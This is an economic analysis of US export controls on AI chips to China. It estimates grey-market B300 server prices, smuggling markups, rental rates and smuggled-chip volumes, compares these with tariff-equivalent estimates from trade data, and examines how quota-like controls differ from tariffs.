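Nvidia and its partners began shipping the B300 in September 2025. Industry sources told Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters, that a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China late that year and about 7 million by the end of April 2026. *倒卖B300* (2026), a report on Shenzhen dealers by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, puts the April price at 5.5 to 7 million yuan and follows it to October. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, by Thubron, repeats a Financial Times figure of more than 8 million yuan for June. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026) also covers that figure.

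Downing gives a price of $2.8 million for early November. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) repeats the Washington Post's figures for later that month. The December price comes from the South China Morning Post, as cited in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). The last column of the table uses the American prices that Pan and colleagues report, $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 from April.

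| Date | Million yuan | Million US dollars | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 | 0.8–1.0 | 1.5–1.9 |
| June | over 8 | over 1.1 | over 2.0 |
| September | over 15 | over 2.2 | over 4.0 |
| 10 October | over 17 | over 2.5 | over 4.5 |
| 9 November | 19 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 25 November | 20–23 | 3.0–3.4 | 5.5–6.2 |
| 3 December | 20 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

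The early prices have the best support. Reuters and the Financial Times both give 4 million yuan for late 2025, and Reuters and 财经杂志 agree on the upper figure for April. For late September, the Washington Post's figure of $2 million is about 10 per cent below 财经杂志's. Other articles on the November price, such as HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026), give the same range as the Post for the same Shenzhen market, so they probably add no independent evidence. The slightly lower December figure isn't evidence that prices fell, because it comes from a different newspaper quoting different dealers.

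### Why published premiums disagree

Newspapers broadly agree on the Chinese price but compare it with very different American prices. The next table divides the same $3 million server price by each American price.

| US price used | Premium | Wedge |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 (Thubron) | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| $500,000–600,000 (Washington Post) | 5–6 | 3.8–4.5 |
| $550,000 (Reuters) | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| $770,000–1.2 million (South China Morning Post) | 2.5–3.9 | 2.1–3.0 |

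The lower American prices are probably what a customer pays when it orders from the manufacturer and waits for delivery. The higher ones look more like the price of a server that is available immediately. According to 方, renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. A server rented out continuously at that rate would bring in about $42,000 a month and pay back $550,000 in 13 months, before running costs, so few owners would resell one at the list price.

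The right comparison depends on how the company would have bought its servers without the controls. Tencent would have ordered from the manufacturer at about $550,000, so for Tencent the premium is around 5.5. A start-up that wanted a few servers immediately would have paid more than that even in the United States, and some of what it pays in China reflects a worldwide shortage.

Tax and delivery dates also affect the ratio. China charges 13 per cent value-added tax on ordinary imports, and some quotes include it. If a $3 million server price includes the tax, about $345,000 of it is tax, which many companies can reclaim. On 8 September a seller offered B300 servers for 10.3 million yuan each, tax included, with delivery in four to eight weeks, while dealers wanted more than 15 million yuan for one in stock. The ratio that month was therefore 2.8 at the first price and more than 4 at the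 second.

### What the markup pays for

A server that sells for $550,000 in America and $3 million on the grey market carries a markup of $2.45 million. Part of the markup covers the sellers' costs and the rest is profit. Jagdish Bhagwati and Bent Hansen, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (1973), modelled smugglers who avoid a tariff but use extra resources to do it. When smuggled and legal goods sell side by side, the tariff sets the price of both, so buyers gain nothing from the smuggling. The government loses revenue and, if smugglers compete freely, their costs absorb what it would have collected. The country is then worse off than if everyone had paid the tariff. It can gain only if smuggling is cheap enough to replace legal imports altogether, and even then it may lose.

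Under a tariff, nobody pays a smuggler more than the legal price. But China has no legal supply of B300s, so the smuggled price can rise until buyers give up or choose another chip, however low the smugglers' costs are. New sellers would normally bring the price down, but they may be unable to obtain servers or unwilling to risk prosecution.

The earlier adjustment for seized servers can be extended to include punishment. If a seller buys a server for c, loses it with probability q and then also pays a penalty F, it breaks even at a price of

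(c + qF) / (1 − q)

If c is $550,000, q is 10 per cent and F is $1 million, the price is $722,000, so the risk adds about $170,000. For risk alone to explain a price of $3 million, the seller would have to lose 61 per cent of its servers. If the seller fears prison as much as a $10 million fine, that share falls to 19 per cent.

Middlemen seem to earn little on each server. One dealer who spoke to 财经杂志 would have accepted about $5,000 for finding a server. Another, before he learned what the machines were worth, thought 10,000 yuan ($1,500) was enough for arranging delivery. But a sale can involve several middlemen, and each one makes the owner harder to identify, so part of their earnings is a cost of concealment. The table below allows $50,000 for all of them combined. That amount and the risk are assumptions, so the split is only illustrative.

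| Part of the $3 million price | US dollars | Who bears or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| American price of the server | 550,000 | Ordinary cost |
| Seizures and punishment | 170,000 | A cost to sellers on average, but profit for those who escape |
| Middlemen and concealment | 50,000 | Mostly a real cost |
| Value-added tax, if included | 345,000 | Revenue for Beijing |
| Scarcity | 1,885,000 | Profit for sellers |

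On these assumptions, scarcity accounts for 77 per cent of the markup. Past prices support a high share. In late 2025 sellers charged about $589,000 for servers that cost $500,000 in the United States. If they paid the American price, their other costs, including the risk of punishment, came to less than $90,000 a server. Those costs must have risen since March 2026, when American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, but they would have to be more than 25 times as high as in late 2025 to explain the whole markup in December.

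The September contract gives a second upper limit, because a seller who meant to deliver at 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million) must have expected to spend less than that.

Old chips have become more expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that the price of a server with five-year-old A100 chips roughly tripled to as much as 600,000 yuan ($82,000). Many of these servers were probably in China before the crackdown, so it didn't raise the cost of smuggling them in, and the price increase on them is almost entirely profit from scarcity.

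A missing warranty, by contrast, lowers what a buyer should be willing to pay. Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. At the 9 per cent annual failure rate used earlier, replacing failed hardware at December's prices would cost up to $270,000 a year and raise the wedge from 4.1 to 5.5. Repairs can reduce that cost. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent Chinese shops that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs.

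If Chinese dealers earn the scarcity profit, the money stays in China. The company that buys the server faces a wedge of 4.1, but the country as a whole pays only the American price and the real costs of smuggling, a total of about $770,000 on the figures above, or a national wedge of about 1.3. Foreign sellers also take a share of the profit, so the true national wedge is higher.

People use up some of the profit in competing for it, which economists call rent-seeking. 财经杂志 describes restaurant owners, gold sellers and beauty-salon owners rushing into the B300 trade, and one dealer who worked at it for two months without completing a sale. The time dealers lose this way is an economic loss caused by the controls, but it doesn't appear on any invoice.

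### How far asking prices can be trusted

Almost every price in the series is an asking price, and there is little evidence of what buyers paid. Resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that they had run out of B300 servers, according to 方, so the $3 million quoted in December may be for a machine that nobody could deliver. Asking prices for unavailable goods are a poor guide to the cost of computing, and stock-outs can also be a sign that supply has reached its limit.

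Middlemen can make a small stock of chips look large. The dealer who made no sales went to a Shenzhen hotel where an owner of B300s was said to be staying, and found 40 or 50 people waiting, all middlemen like him. If five of them advertise the same server, a count of advertisements will include it five times. Quoted prices may also include commissions that several middlemen hope to collect.

Advertised quotes can be too low or too high. A swindler who never intends to deliver has a reason to quote less than the going price. An honest seller who asks too much keeps advertising because nobody buys. False buyers are also common. One sent the dealer a forged bank statement. In a memory-chip deal, an intermediary disappeared with more than 8 million yuan.

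Even a genuine offer may have conditions that change the price. One owner would sell a server from stock only to a buyer who ordered eight more for later delivery. If the first cost 15 million yuan and the others 10.3 million each, the average price would be 10.8 million, but a dealer quoting the current price would probably say 15 million.

Orders for later delivery are cheaper partly because sellers often break them. The September contract set a penalty of 5 per cent for late delivery and 30 per cent for selling the servers to someone else. A seller who has promised a server for 7 million yuan and can now sell it for 13 million gains 3.9 million by breaking the contract and paying the 30 per cent penalty. The same dealer said the B300s on immediate sale had all come from broken contracts. A company that orders at the lower price may therefore end up paying the higher one, less any compensation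 it can collect.

Loan documents are better evidence, because a bank has a reason to check that the goods exist. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, reports that a Beijing company borrowed 200 million yuan, or 6.25 million yuan per server, to buy 32 B300 servers, according to documents seen by Bloomberg. Banks seldom lend the full price, so the loan is compatible with the price of about 9 million yuan that a supplier quoted for later delivery in early August.

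China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) describes older records from a Chinese central-bank credit registry. They include up to 512 servers with a declared value of 1.42 billion yuan in 2024, or about 2.8 million yuan each. The records do not show that these servers contained banned chips, and a borrower may overstate the value of equipment it offers as security.

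None of these problems alone could easily produce a rise from 4 million to 20 million yuan. Several newspapers with different sources found the price rising throughout 2026, so the upward trend is reliable. The price in any one month is much less reliable, and a wedge of 4.1 is best read as what a buyer would have paid if it had accepted the asking price and received a working server.

### Rental rates inside China

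Rents should measure the wedge better than server prices do, because a renter pays only for the months it uses and does not have to guess what a smuggled server will be worth next year. Pan and colleagues report that renting a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month in April on a one-year contract, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. Datasection, the Japanese provider that rented chips to Tencent, expected to earn about $3 an hour from each of its own B300s. The ratio is 1.6, the same as the wedge implied by April's server price of 7 million yuan. The match is partly luck, because a one-year contract usually costs more per hour than a longer one.

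After the November rule restricted rentals abroad, companies looked for servers inside China. 方 reports that B300 rents there rose by almost 10 per cent between mid-November and early December. American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 because chips were easier to find. Together, these changes raised the ratio of Chinese to American rents by about 18 per cent.

Server prices appear to have risen much faster, from $2 million in late September to at least $3 million two months later, but most of that increase came before the rule. From 9 November to the end of the month, the asking price rose from $2.8 million to between $3.0 million and $3.4 million, or 7 to 21 per cent, which is similar to the rise in rents.

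The price and rent levels are harder to reconcile. In April, a server that cost 7 million yuan and earned 190,000 a month would have paid for itself in 37 months, before running costs. At a price of 20 million yuan and a rent 10 per cent above April's, payback would take eight years, longer than most buyers could expect to use the server. Either rents more than doubled between April and December, or few investors paid $3 million for a server to rent out.

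According to Pan and colleagues, many large Chinese companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware because they fear American sanctions. That should raise rents and hold down server prices, which makes the gap more puzzling. President Trump has also said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two to three years, once newer hardware is out, and a buyer who believed him would not pay the equivalent of eight years' rent for a server now.

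A rental price can also mislead if the length of the contract is unknown. The loan documents described a 432 million yuan deal to rent the same 32 servers to the AI company Moonshot. That is about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimated was 4.5 times the American rate. The fee works out at $29 per chip per hour if the contract lasts one year and $5.80 if it lasts five. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner.

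Chinese rents have at times been lower than American ones. In 2024, Chinese data centres charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, against about $10 in the United States, according to a Financial Times report described in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The wedge was about 0.6 for a company that could do its work on A100s, almost two years after the United States banned exports of the chip to China.

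### How many chips get through

Researchers and journalists have estimated the number of smuggled chips in several ways, and the results differ by more than a factor of ten. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Stan reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total so far at hundreds of thousands. That figure is hard to compare with others without knowing which years and types of chip it covers.

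Another method estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* covers about three months in 2025. DIGITIMES reported that a server with eight B200s then cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50 per cent above the standard price. If all the sales had been B200 servers, $1 billion would have bought 2,000 to 2,400 of them, or 16,000 to 19,000 chips. At that rate, a year's sales would be 65,000 to 76,000 chips, about half the think tank's middle estimate for 2024. One distributor reportedly sold several hundred servers for nearly $400 million, so missing or double-counting a single large distributor could change the total considerably.

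The sales method needs an up-to-date price. At $3 million a server, $1 billion buys 333 servers, or about 2,700 chips. Using the 2025 price for sales made in late 2026 would overestimate the number of chips about sixfold.

Physical evidence covers much less of the market. The 512 servers in the credit records would hold about 4,100 chips if each had eight, but nobody has shown that they were smuggled. A middleman who visited three warehouses in September 2026 told 财经杂志 that he had seen at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. He could not know how many others had already left the warehouses.

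If each of the 140,000 chips in the middle estimate were as powerful as an H100, they would equal 5 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese companies. Several years of smuggling could double or triple that share. This much compute is enough to matter to individual developers, but it is less than Chinese companies rented abroad before the November rule.

The training run in the earlier example, which used 30,000 H100-class chips, would need about 1,700 B300 servers. These would cost $5 billion at December's asking price, compared with $900 million in the United States. An order of that size would exhaust any stock that dealers have described, so the buyer could not expect the price to hold for the whole order.

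### Whether the controls bite or leak

A high grey-market price can be evidence both that some chips get through and that buyers want many more than they can get. If the elasticity of demand for these servers is 1, a price 5.5 times the American one means that Chinese buyers obtain 18 per cent of what they would buy at the American price. If the elasticity is 0.5, they obtain 43 per cent. If they would have bought 2 million chips without the controls, an elasticity of 1 implies that smugglers supply 360,000. That would be a large leak, even though the controls would still be stopping about four-fifths of the trade.

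Stricter enforcement and stronger demand both raise the grey-market price, and both occurred in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the March prosecution frightened middlemen and sharply reduced the number of diverted servers. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal server exports. Meanwhile, three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models had grown by as much as six or seven times between December 2025 and the following February and March. Without knowing how many servers dealers sold, we cannot tell how much each cause contributed to the rise in server prices from April to October.

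November is a cleaner test because Chinese rents rose while American rents fell, whereas a worldwide surge in demand would have raised both. The new rule is the most likely explanation, since it raised demand inside China and freed chips elsewhere.

A high premium also makes further smuggling more likely. If each lost server carried a $1 million penalty, as assumed earlier, a smuggler in late 2025 would have lost money if the authorities caught more than about 6 per cent of shipments. At December's asking price, a smuggler who could still obtain servers for $550,000 would make a profit until the authorities caught 61 per cent.

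## Estimating a tariff equivalent from trade data

Economists can also measure how tightly the controls restrict Chinese buyers by using customs records of the value of legal shipments to estimate a tariff equivalent, which is the tax rate that would have cut trade by as much as the controls did. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) puts it at about 4 to 7 per cent for US chip exports to China, whereas the grey-market price of a B300 server in December 2026 implies about 450 per cent. If servers make up 70 per cent of an unrestricted buyer's costs, the lower figures give a wedge of 1.03 to 1.05 and the higher one gives about 4.1, so they cannot both describe what AI computing costs in China today.

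### Comparing prices

The price-gap method compares the price inside the restricted market with the price outside it:

t = price inside / price outside − 1

UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, calls this price comparison the direct method in its training material, to distinguish it from the indirect method, which starts from the effect on trade. The two prices have to be for the same product, at the same time and on the same terms of sale, and the economist has to remove any tax or freight that the buyer would have paid anyway.

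*How Much Do Non-Tariff Measures Cost?*, published by the US International Trade Commission, describes the price-gap method as appealing because it needs few assumptions, but notes that economists seldom have accurate prices for narrow enough products in many countries. They more often use trade values, which customs offices publish every month. AI servers are easier to compare than most products because a B300 server is the same machine in Shenzhen and in Texas, but the Chinese price is usually only an asking price.

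### Measuring the fall in trade

The indirect method uses a gravity equation, which predicts trade between two countries from their size, the distance between them and other lasting features of the relationship. Economists add a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when a control takes effect. Its coefficient, β, is the change in the logarithm of trade associated with the control.

To turn β into a tax, the economist needs the trade elasticity, θ, the percentage by which trade falls when its cost to the buyer rises by 1 per cent. A tax at rate t multiplies the cost by 1 + t, so it changes the logarithm of trade by −θ × ln(1 + t). Setting this equal to β gives

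t = exp(−β/θ) − 1

Bonnet and colleagues' preferred estimate for US chips is β = −0.243, which means trade fell by 1 − exp(−0.243), or 21.6 per cent. The equivalent tax is 6.3 per cent if θ is 4 and 4.1 per cent if θ is 6.

The trade elasticity, θ, is usually larger than the elasticity of compute demand, ε. When American chips become more expensive, a buyer can use less computing or buy chips from another country. θ includes both responses, while ε includes only the first. The two would be about equal for a chip that no other country can supply.

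Economists applied gravity equations to export controls long before the AI chip rules. Using data on seven high-tech sectors from 1994 to 2004, Sundaram and Richardson (2013), in *Peers and Tiers and US High-Tech Export Controls*, grouped importing countries by the security threat they posed and compared sales to each group with sales to a default group. The United States sold less than expected to the high-threat group, but its traditional rivals sold more than expected. Overall, ten major exporters sold the countries considered threats only half as much high-tech as expected. By the formula above, halving trade is equivalent to a tax of 15 per cent if θ is 5 and 26 per cent if θ is 3.

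*Sizing Up US Export Disincentives*, a companion brief by Richardson and Sundaram, estimated that controls deterred $15 billion to $25 billion of American high-tech exports in the early 1990s and considerably less in later years. Controls may not explain all of a shortfall measured between groups of countries, because high-threat countries may trade less for other reasons, such as poor diplomatic relations or sanctions on their banks. A study that follows the same trade before and after a new rule avoids much of this problem.

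### US chip exports from 2017 to 2024

Bonnet and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, did this with monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024. They covered the United States, the European Union, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, though the series for the last three end earlier. They chose 32 six-digit product codes from the Harmonized System, which customs offices use worldwide: 13 for chips and other finished components, 17 for chipmaking equipment and 2 for wafers. They counted Hong Kong and Macao as part of China, and excluded rules aimed at single companies such as Huawei, leaving four waves of general controls.

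| Wave | Main change | Chip codes affected | Equipment codes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Licences for goods with military end uses | 1 | 0 |
| August 2022 | Licences for Nvidia's A100 and H100 | 5 | 0 |
| October 2022 | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 11 | 5 |
| November 2023 | Tighter limits on both | 11 | 5 |

The method is a triple difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that US exports of controlled products fall by 40 per cent to China and by 10 per cent to the rest of the world. Exports to China are then at 0.60 / 0.90, or 67 per cent, of the level they would have reached if they had fallen only as much as exports elsewhere. Some of this gap may reflect generally weaker Chinese demand. If exports of uncontrolled products fall by 15 per cent to China and do not change elsewhere, weaker demand accounts for a fall to 85 per cent. Dividing 0.67 by 0.85 gives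 0.78, so the method attributes a fall of about 22 per cent to the controls.

Bonnet and colleagues estimated the real effect in two ways. Their preferred method, Poisson regression, keeps the months in which a product had no exports, and gives the fall of 21.6 per cent. An ordinary regression on the logarithm of trade drops those months and gives a fall of 36.1 per cent. They then used a simplified conversion, dividing each percentage fall by an elasticity of 5, a standard value for manufactured goods that differ from one maker to another. This gives tariff equivalents of 4.3 and 7.2 per cent. Using elasticities of 3 and 7 widens the range to between 3 and 12 per cent.

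The simplified conversion, dividing by 5, works for small changes in trade but not for large ones. The exponential formula gives 5.0 and 9.4 per cent for the same two estimates. More seriously, trade cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so the simplified conversion cannot give a tax above 20 per cent, even for a complete ban.

The estimate of 21.6 per cent is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that runs from no fall to a fall of 39 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues' charts show that American chip exports to China began to decline in the second half of 2021, a year before the main controls, while exports to the rest of the world stayed fairly steady. Some of the fall may therefore have another cause. The economists found no such earlier trend in other countries' exports, but their check did not cover the American figures.

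The results for chipmaking equipment are different. American exports to China showed no significant change, while exports from the other six economies rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union, 94 per cent for Singapore and 65 per cent for Japan, but Taiwan's exports fell by 38 per cent. The rise took about eight months to become large. Bonnet and colleagues convert the rise into a subsidy of 4.5 to 13.2 per cent, although one sentence in their paper gives 13 to 28 per cent. A stricter regression that allows for changes in each country's demand for broad groups of products reduces the estimated rise to 37 per cent.

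Chinese factories can use additional equipment to make more domestic chips, although this does not lower the price of an AI chip immediately. The controls that raised the wedge on American chips may therefore have helped to lower the wedge on Chinese chips a few years later.

### Quantities and unit prices

A fall in the value of trade can mean fewer chips or cheaper chips. Hayakawa (2024) separated the two in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, using monthly data from January 2018 to September 2023 on 672 kinds of machinery, 36 exporting countries and 190 importing ones. After October 2022, the value of American processor exports to China fell by 64 per cent relative to his comparison group, and the quantity fell by 56 per cent. The average price per unit did not change significantly.

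Hayakawa concludes that American companies sold fewer of the same products. A tax or a shortage would normally raise the price, but he argues that this effect may be weak here because the United States bans advanced chips instead of taxing them. Scarcity could also have raised the price of each chip while sales shifted towards older, cheaper ones, so that the two changes cancelled out. Customs records contain only the price that the exporter charges, so if a dealer in Shenzhen later resells the chip for five times as much, the trade statistics don't include the markup.

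Hayakawa's estimated fall of 64 per cent is larger than Bonnet and colleagues' 22 per cent partly because he looked only at processors. He also compared American exports to China with other countries' exports of the same product to China. If a Chinese company switches from an American supplier to a Malaysian one, the American figure falls and the comparison figure rises, so the switch counts twice, which Hayakawa acknowledges can exaggerate the effect. This choice of comparison may also explain why he finds a fall of 63 per cent in American equipment exports where Bonnet and colleagues find no significant change.

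Hayakawa's price data also make it hard to treat the rise in other countries' equipment exports as the effect of a subsidy. From April 2023, when Japan had just announced its own restrictions and Dutch ones were on the way, the average price of Japanese and Dutch equipment sold to China more than doubled. Hayakawa attributes this to buyers who expected a shortage. The average may also have risen because some buyers chose more advanced machines, but a subsidy would have lowered the prices they paid.

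South Korea is a useful case because it makes much of the world's memory. *The Impact of US Export Controls on Korean Semiconductor Exports* (Kim and Cho, 2024) uses trade data from January 2018 to March 2024 with ten-digit product codes, which are much narrower than the six-digit ones. Korean chip exports to China fell by 13.7 per cent after October 2022, and memory exports by 31.9 per cent. The quantity of memory hardly changed, but its average price fell by 34.6 per cent. Kim and Cho interpret this as a shift towards simpler memory that the controls did not cover. Alternatively, the AI boom may have led companies outside China to buy more of Korea's expensive high-bandwidth memory, which would have made sales to China look cheap by comparison even if the controls had not affected them.

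The next table applies the exponential formula to the main estimates. A negative figure means trade rose, as it would under a subsidy.

| Exports to China | Change in value | t if θ = 3 | t if θ = 5 | t if θ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chips (Bonnet and colleagues, Poisson) | −22% | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| US chips (Bonnet and colleagues, logarithms) | −36% | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| US processors (Hayakawa) | −64% | 41% | 23% | 16% |
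| Korean memory (Kim and Cho) | −32% | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| Taiwanese computer parts, including GPUs (Hayakawa) | +26% | −7% | −5% | −3% |

Even the highest figure, 41 per cent, is less than a tenth of the 450 per cent from the grey market.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap comes from timing. Bonnet and colleagues' data end in August 2024, and in late 2025 dealers were still asking only about 20 per cent more than the American price for a B300 server. Most of the rise to 450 per cent took place in 2026, so no study of earlier trade could have detected it. The tariff equivalent in 2024 was quite possibly well below 50 per cent.

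Even so, 4 to 7 per cent is not a good estimate for AI chips in 2024, because the product codes mix them with ordinary ones. Bonnet and colleagues' 13 codes for finished components include diodes, transistors, solar cells and light-emitting diodes. The table shows the tax on the affected chips that would produce the same overall fall of 21.6 per cent if the controls affected only some of the trade in the controlled codes and the rest did not change.

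| Affected share of trade | Fall in affected trade | t if θ = 5 | t if θ = 3 | t if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 43% | 12% | 21% | 76% |
| 30% | 72% | 29% | 53% | 256% |
| 25% | 86% | 49% | 94% | 629% |

If the controls affected 21.6 per cent of the trade, they would have ended that part completely, and no tax would be high enough to match them. An average of 5 per cent could therefore reflect either a mild restriction on all of the trade or a near-ban on about a fifth of it.

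Kim and Cho tested how much mixed codes matter by estimating the effect with and without singling out the products on the US control list. Without that step, the estimated fall in Korean memory exports is 25 per cent instead of 31.9, as one would expect if uncontrolled products dilute the result. But for all chips together, the estimated fall is slightly larger, at 15.4 per cent instead of 13.7. The test is weak because about 92 per cent of Korea's chip exports to China are under codes linked to the control list. Kim and Cho also could not directly match the list's entries for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, so their study provides little evidence about AI chips.

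Mixed codes hide changes in quality too. At the prices IFP estimated for 2025, a Chinese company could replace one H100 at $25,000 with two H20s at $12,000 each. The value of trade would fall by only 4 per cent, which the formula converts into a tax of less than 1 per cent at θ = 5. But a developer training a model would care about peak performance, and the two H20s together have 30 per cent of the H100's, so each unit of it costs 3.2 times as much.

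Many AI chips are also missing from the data. None of the 32 codes belongs to the headings for computers or computer parts, 8471 and 8473, so a complete server would not appear even if it were exported openly. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, and shipments from there to China are not American exports. Hayakawa tested one of the missing codes, a code for computer parts that he treats as the code for GPUs. From September 2022, Taiwan's exports to China under this code rose by 26 per cent in value and 40 per cent in quantity.

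Hayakawa attributes this to Chinese companies buying the A800 and H800. The code also covers other computer parts, so the match is imperfect. But the result is consistent with the low wedge that chip specifications imply for those two chips in the first year of the controls.

In data for 2026, the $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200s that Nvidia sold between August and October may appear as American exports, because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. This could look like a sudden recovery of trade in a regression, although the buyers were paying more than before and received few chips.

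Smuggling through third countries is a less convincing explanation. If a dealer sends chips to Malaysia and then on to China, recorded American exports to China fall and exports to Malaysia rise. Because Malaysia is in the comparison group, both changes increase the estimated effect, which would make the tariff equivalent too high, not too low. Bonnet and colleagues looked for rerouting in American exports to the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and found no significant change. This doesn't rule out server smuggling, since the product codes they used don't cover servers.

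The elasticity matters a great deal, but it could not close the gap alone. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm et al., 2023) shows that ordinary gravity equations produce elasticities of 3 to 7, and that omitted factors can inflate them. For example, a government may set a low tariff on a product its people particularly like, and an economist may then attribute to the tariff some trade that is due to their tastes. Bonnet and colleagues add that elasticities tend to rise over time as companies change suppliers. Dividing one or two years of adjustment by a long-run elasticity therefore understates the tariff equivalent.

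An elasticity of 5 is especially doubtful for the best AI chips, which have few substitutes. At that elasticity, a 450 per cent tax would cut trade to about one five-thousandth of its former level, and no estimate of smuggling into China is close to that low. But getting 450 per cent from β = −0.243 requires an elasticity (θ) of 0.14, which is implausible for a group of codes that includes diodes and transistors made in many countries. A low elasticity can explain both figures if the codes mix controlled chips with other goods. With an elasticity of 1, for example, a near-ban on 26 per cent of the trade is enough to produce the estimated β.

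The two figures therefore describe different goods in different years. The grey-market price, despite its faults, is the better guide to the cost of AI computing in late 2026. The 4 to 7 per cent figure is an estimate of how much the controls restricted all American chip trade with China up to 2024. Using it as the AI wedge would make the controls seem to add very little to the cost of AI computing.

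### Data for AI compute

Some of the records needed for a better estimate already exist. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), written for the US Census Bureau, Basker and Kamal used export transactions that carry the government's own control classifications, so they did not have to guess from broad product codes which goods were controlled. They found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, and they used the data to study the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. An economist could use the same records to separate advanced AI chips from ordinary processors.

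American trade records would miss the chips that go directly from Taiwan to China. An economist would also need records from Taiwan and from the countries where companies assemble servers, and would have to follow each shipment to its final user. Licence applications could identify some of these users, since BIS asks who will use the chips. Data on rented chips would have to come from the data centres' accounts, because the chips don't cross a border when a Chinese company rents them.

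The quantity should be in units of computing, since adding up dollars would repeat the H20 problem. TPP would be a reasonable start, because exporters already have to calculate it to know whether they need a licence. Adjusting for measured utilisation would then convert peak performance into usable FLOP.

Prices would have to come from invoices or loan documents for the same server in the same month. *Estimating Ad Valorem Equivalents of Non-Tariff Measures* (Cadot, Gourdon and van Tongeren) combines estimates from prices and from trade volumes for about 5,000 goods in 80 countries. With both kinds of data for AI chips, an economist could estimate the elasticity instead of borrowing it from other industries. If Chinese companies paid 5.5 times the American price and obtained 30 per cent of what they would have bought at that price, the elasticity would be ln(1/0.30) / ln(5.5), or about 0.7.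 The hardest number to find would be how much they would have bought without the controls. China's share of Nvidia's sales before October 2022 is one possible starting point, but demand for AI has changed so much since then that the estimate would be rough.

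## When controls act as a limit on quantity instead of a price

A grey-market price or a tariff equivalent measures the cost of computing power only if buyers who pay it can get more. By December 2026, Chinese companies were having trouble getting more chips through several channels at once. If no more chips are available, a price of $3 million for a B300 server reflects demand for the servers already on sale, and can't be used to estimate what it would cost China to double its number of servers.

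### When a tariff and a quota have the same effect

In the earlier example, a 50 per cent tariff and a quota of 1,000 chips both led to 1,000 sales at $60,000 each. Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1965 that this equivalence depends on competition among foreign sellers, among domestic producers and among holders of import licences. If any of them has market power, a tariff and a quota that let in the same number of imports can produce different prices.

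Suppose Huawei is the only Chinese chipmaker and its chips are as good as imported ones, which cost $60,000 after a tariff. At that price companies want 1,000 chips, so they buy the 800 that Huawei makes and import the other 200. Huawei can't charge more, because its customers would import instead. If the government replaces the tariff with a quota of 200 imports, customers who can't get an imported chip can buy only from Huawei, so it can raise its price. Suppose also that demand falls by 20 chips for each $1,000 rise in price, and that Huawei's cost of making one more chip starts at $20,000 and rises by $50 with each chip. Huawei then earns the most by making only 533 chips and charging about $73,300.

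In reality several Chinese chipmakers compete, and in 2026 they had little reason to hold back chips they could sell. But a shortage of imports still lets them charge more. Under a tariff, they could not raise their price above that of the taxed import.

Licences can also break the equivalence. King reports a cap of 75,000 H200s per Chinese customer, lower than the 100,000 in James's account. Under such a cap, a company willing to pay double for another 10,000 chips can't buy them, even if another company leaves part of its allowance unused. Under a tariff, the chips would go to whoever would pay the most for them.

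### What happens when demand doubles

Even with full competition, the two policies have the same effect only while demand doesn't change. The companies in the earlier example spend $60 million on chips whatever the price. The table shows what happens if they double their budget to $120 million, and then if their government also pays half the price of every chip.

| | 50 per cent tariff | Quota of 1,000 chips |
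|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 chips at $60,000 | 1,000 chips at $60,000 |
| Demand doubles | 2,000 chips at $60,000 | 1,000 chips at $120,000 |
| The government also pays half | 4,000 chips at $60,000 | 1,000 chips at $240,000 |

The subsidy costs $120 million in both columns. It buys 2,000 more chips under the tariff but none under the quota, where the companies use the money to bid against one another and the whole $120 million becomes profit for the sellers. Under a quota, a government could still use a subsidy to move chips from one company to another, or it could pay for new factories, which would raise the limit after a few years.

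Most real markets lie between the two columns. The elasticity of supply, η, is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they supply when the price rises by 1 per cent. It is zero under a quota and infinite under a fixed wedge. When demand doubles, the quantity is multiplied by 2^(η/(η + ε)), where ε is the elasticity of compute demand. The next table uses an ε of 1.

| η | Quantity multiplied by | Price multiplied by |
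|---|---|---|
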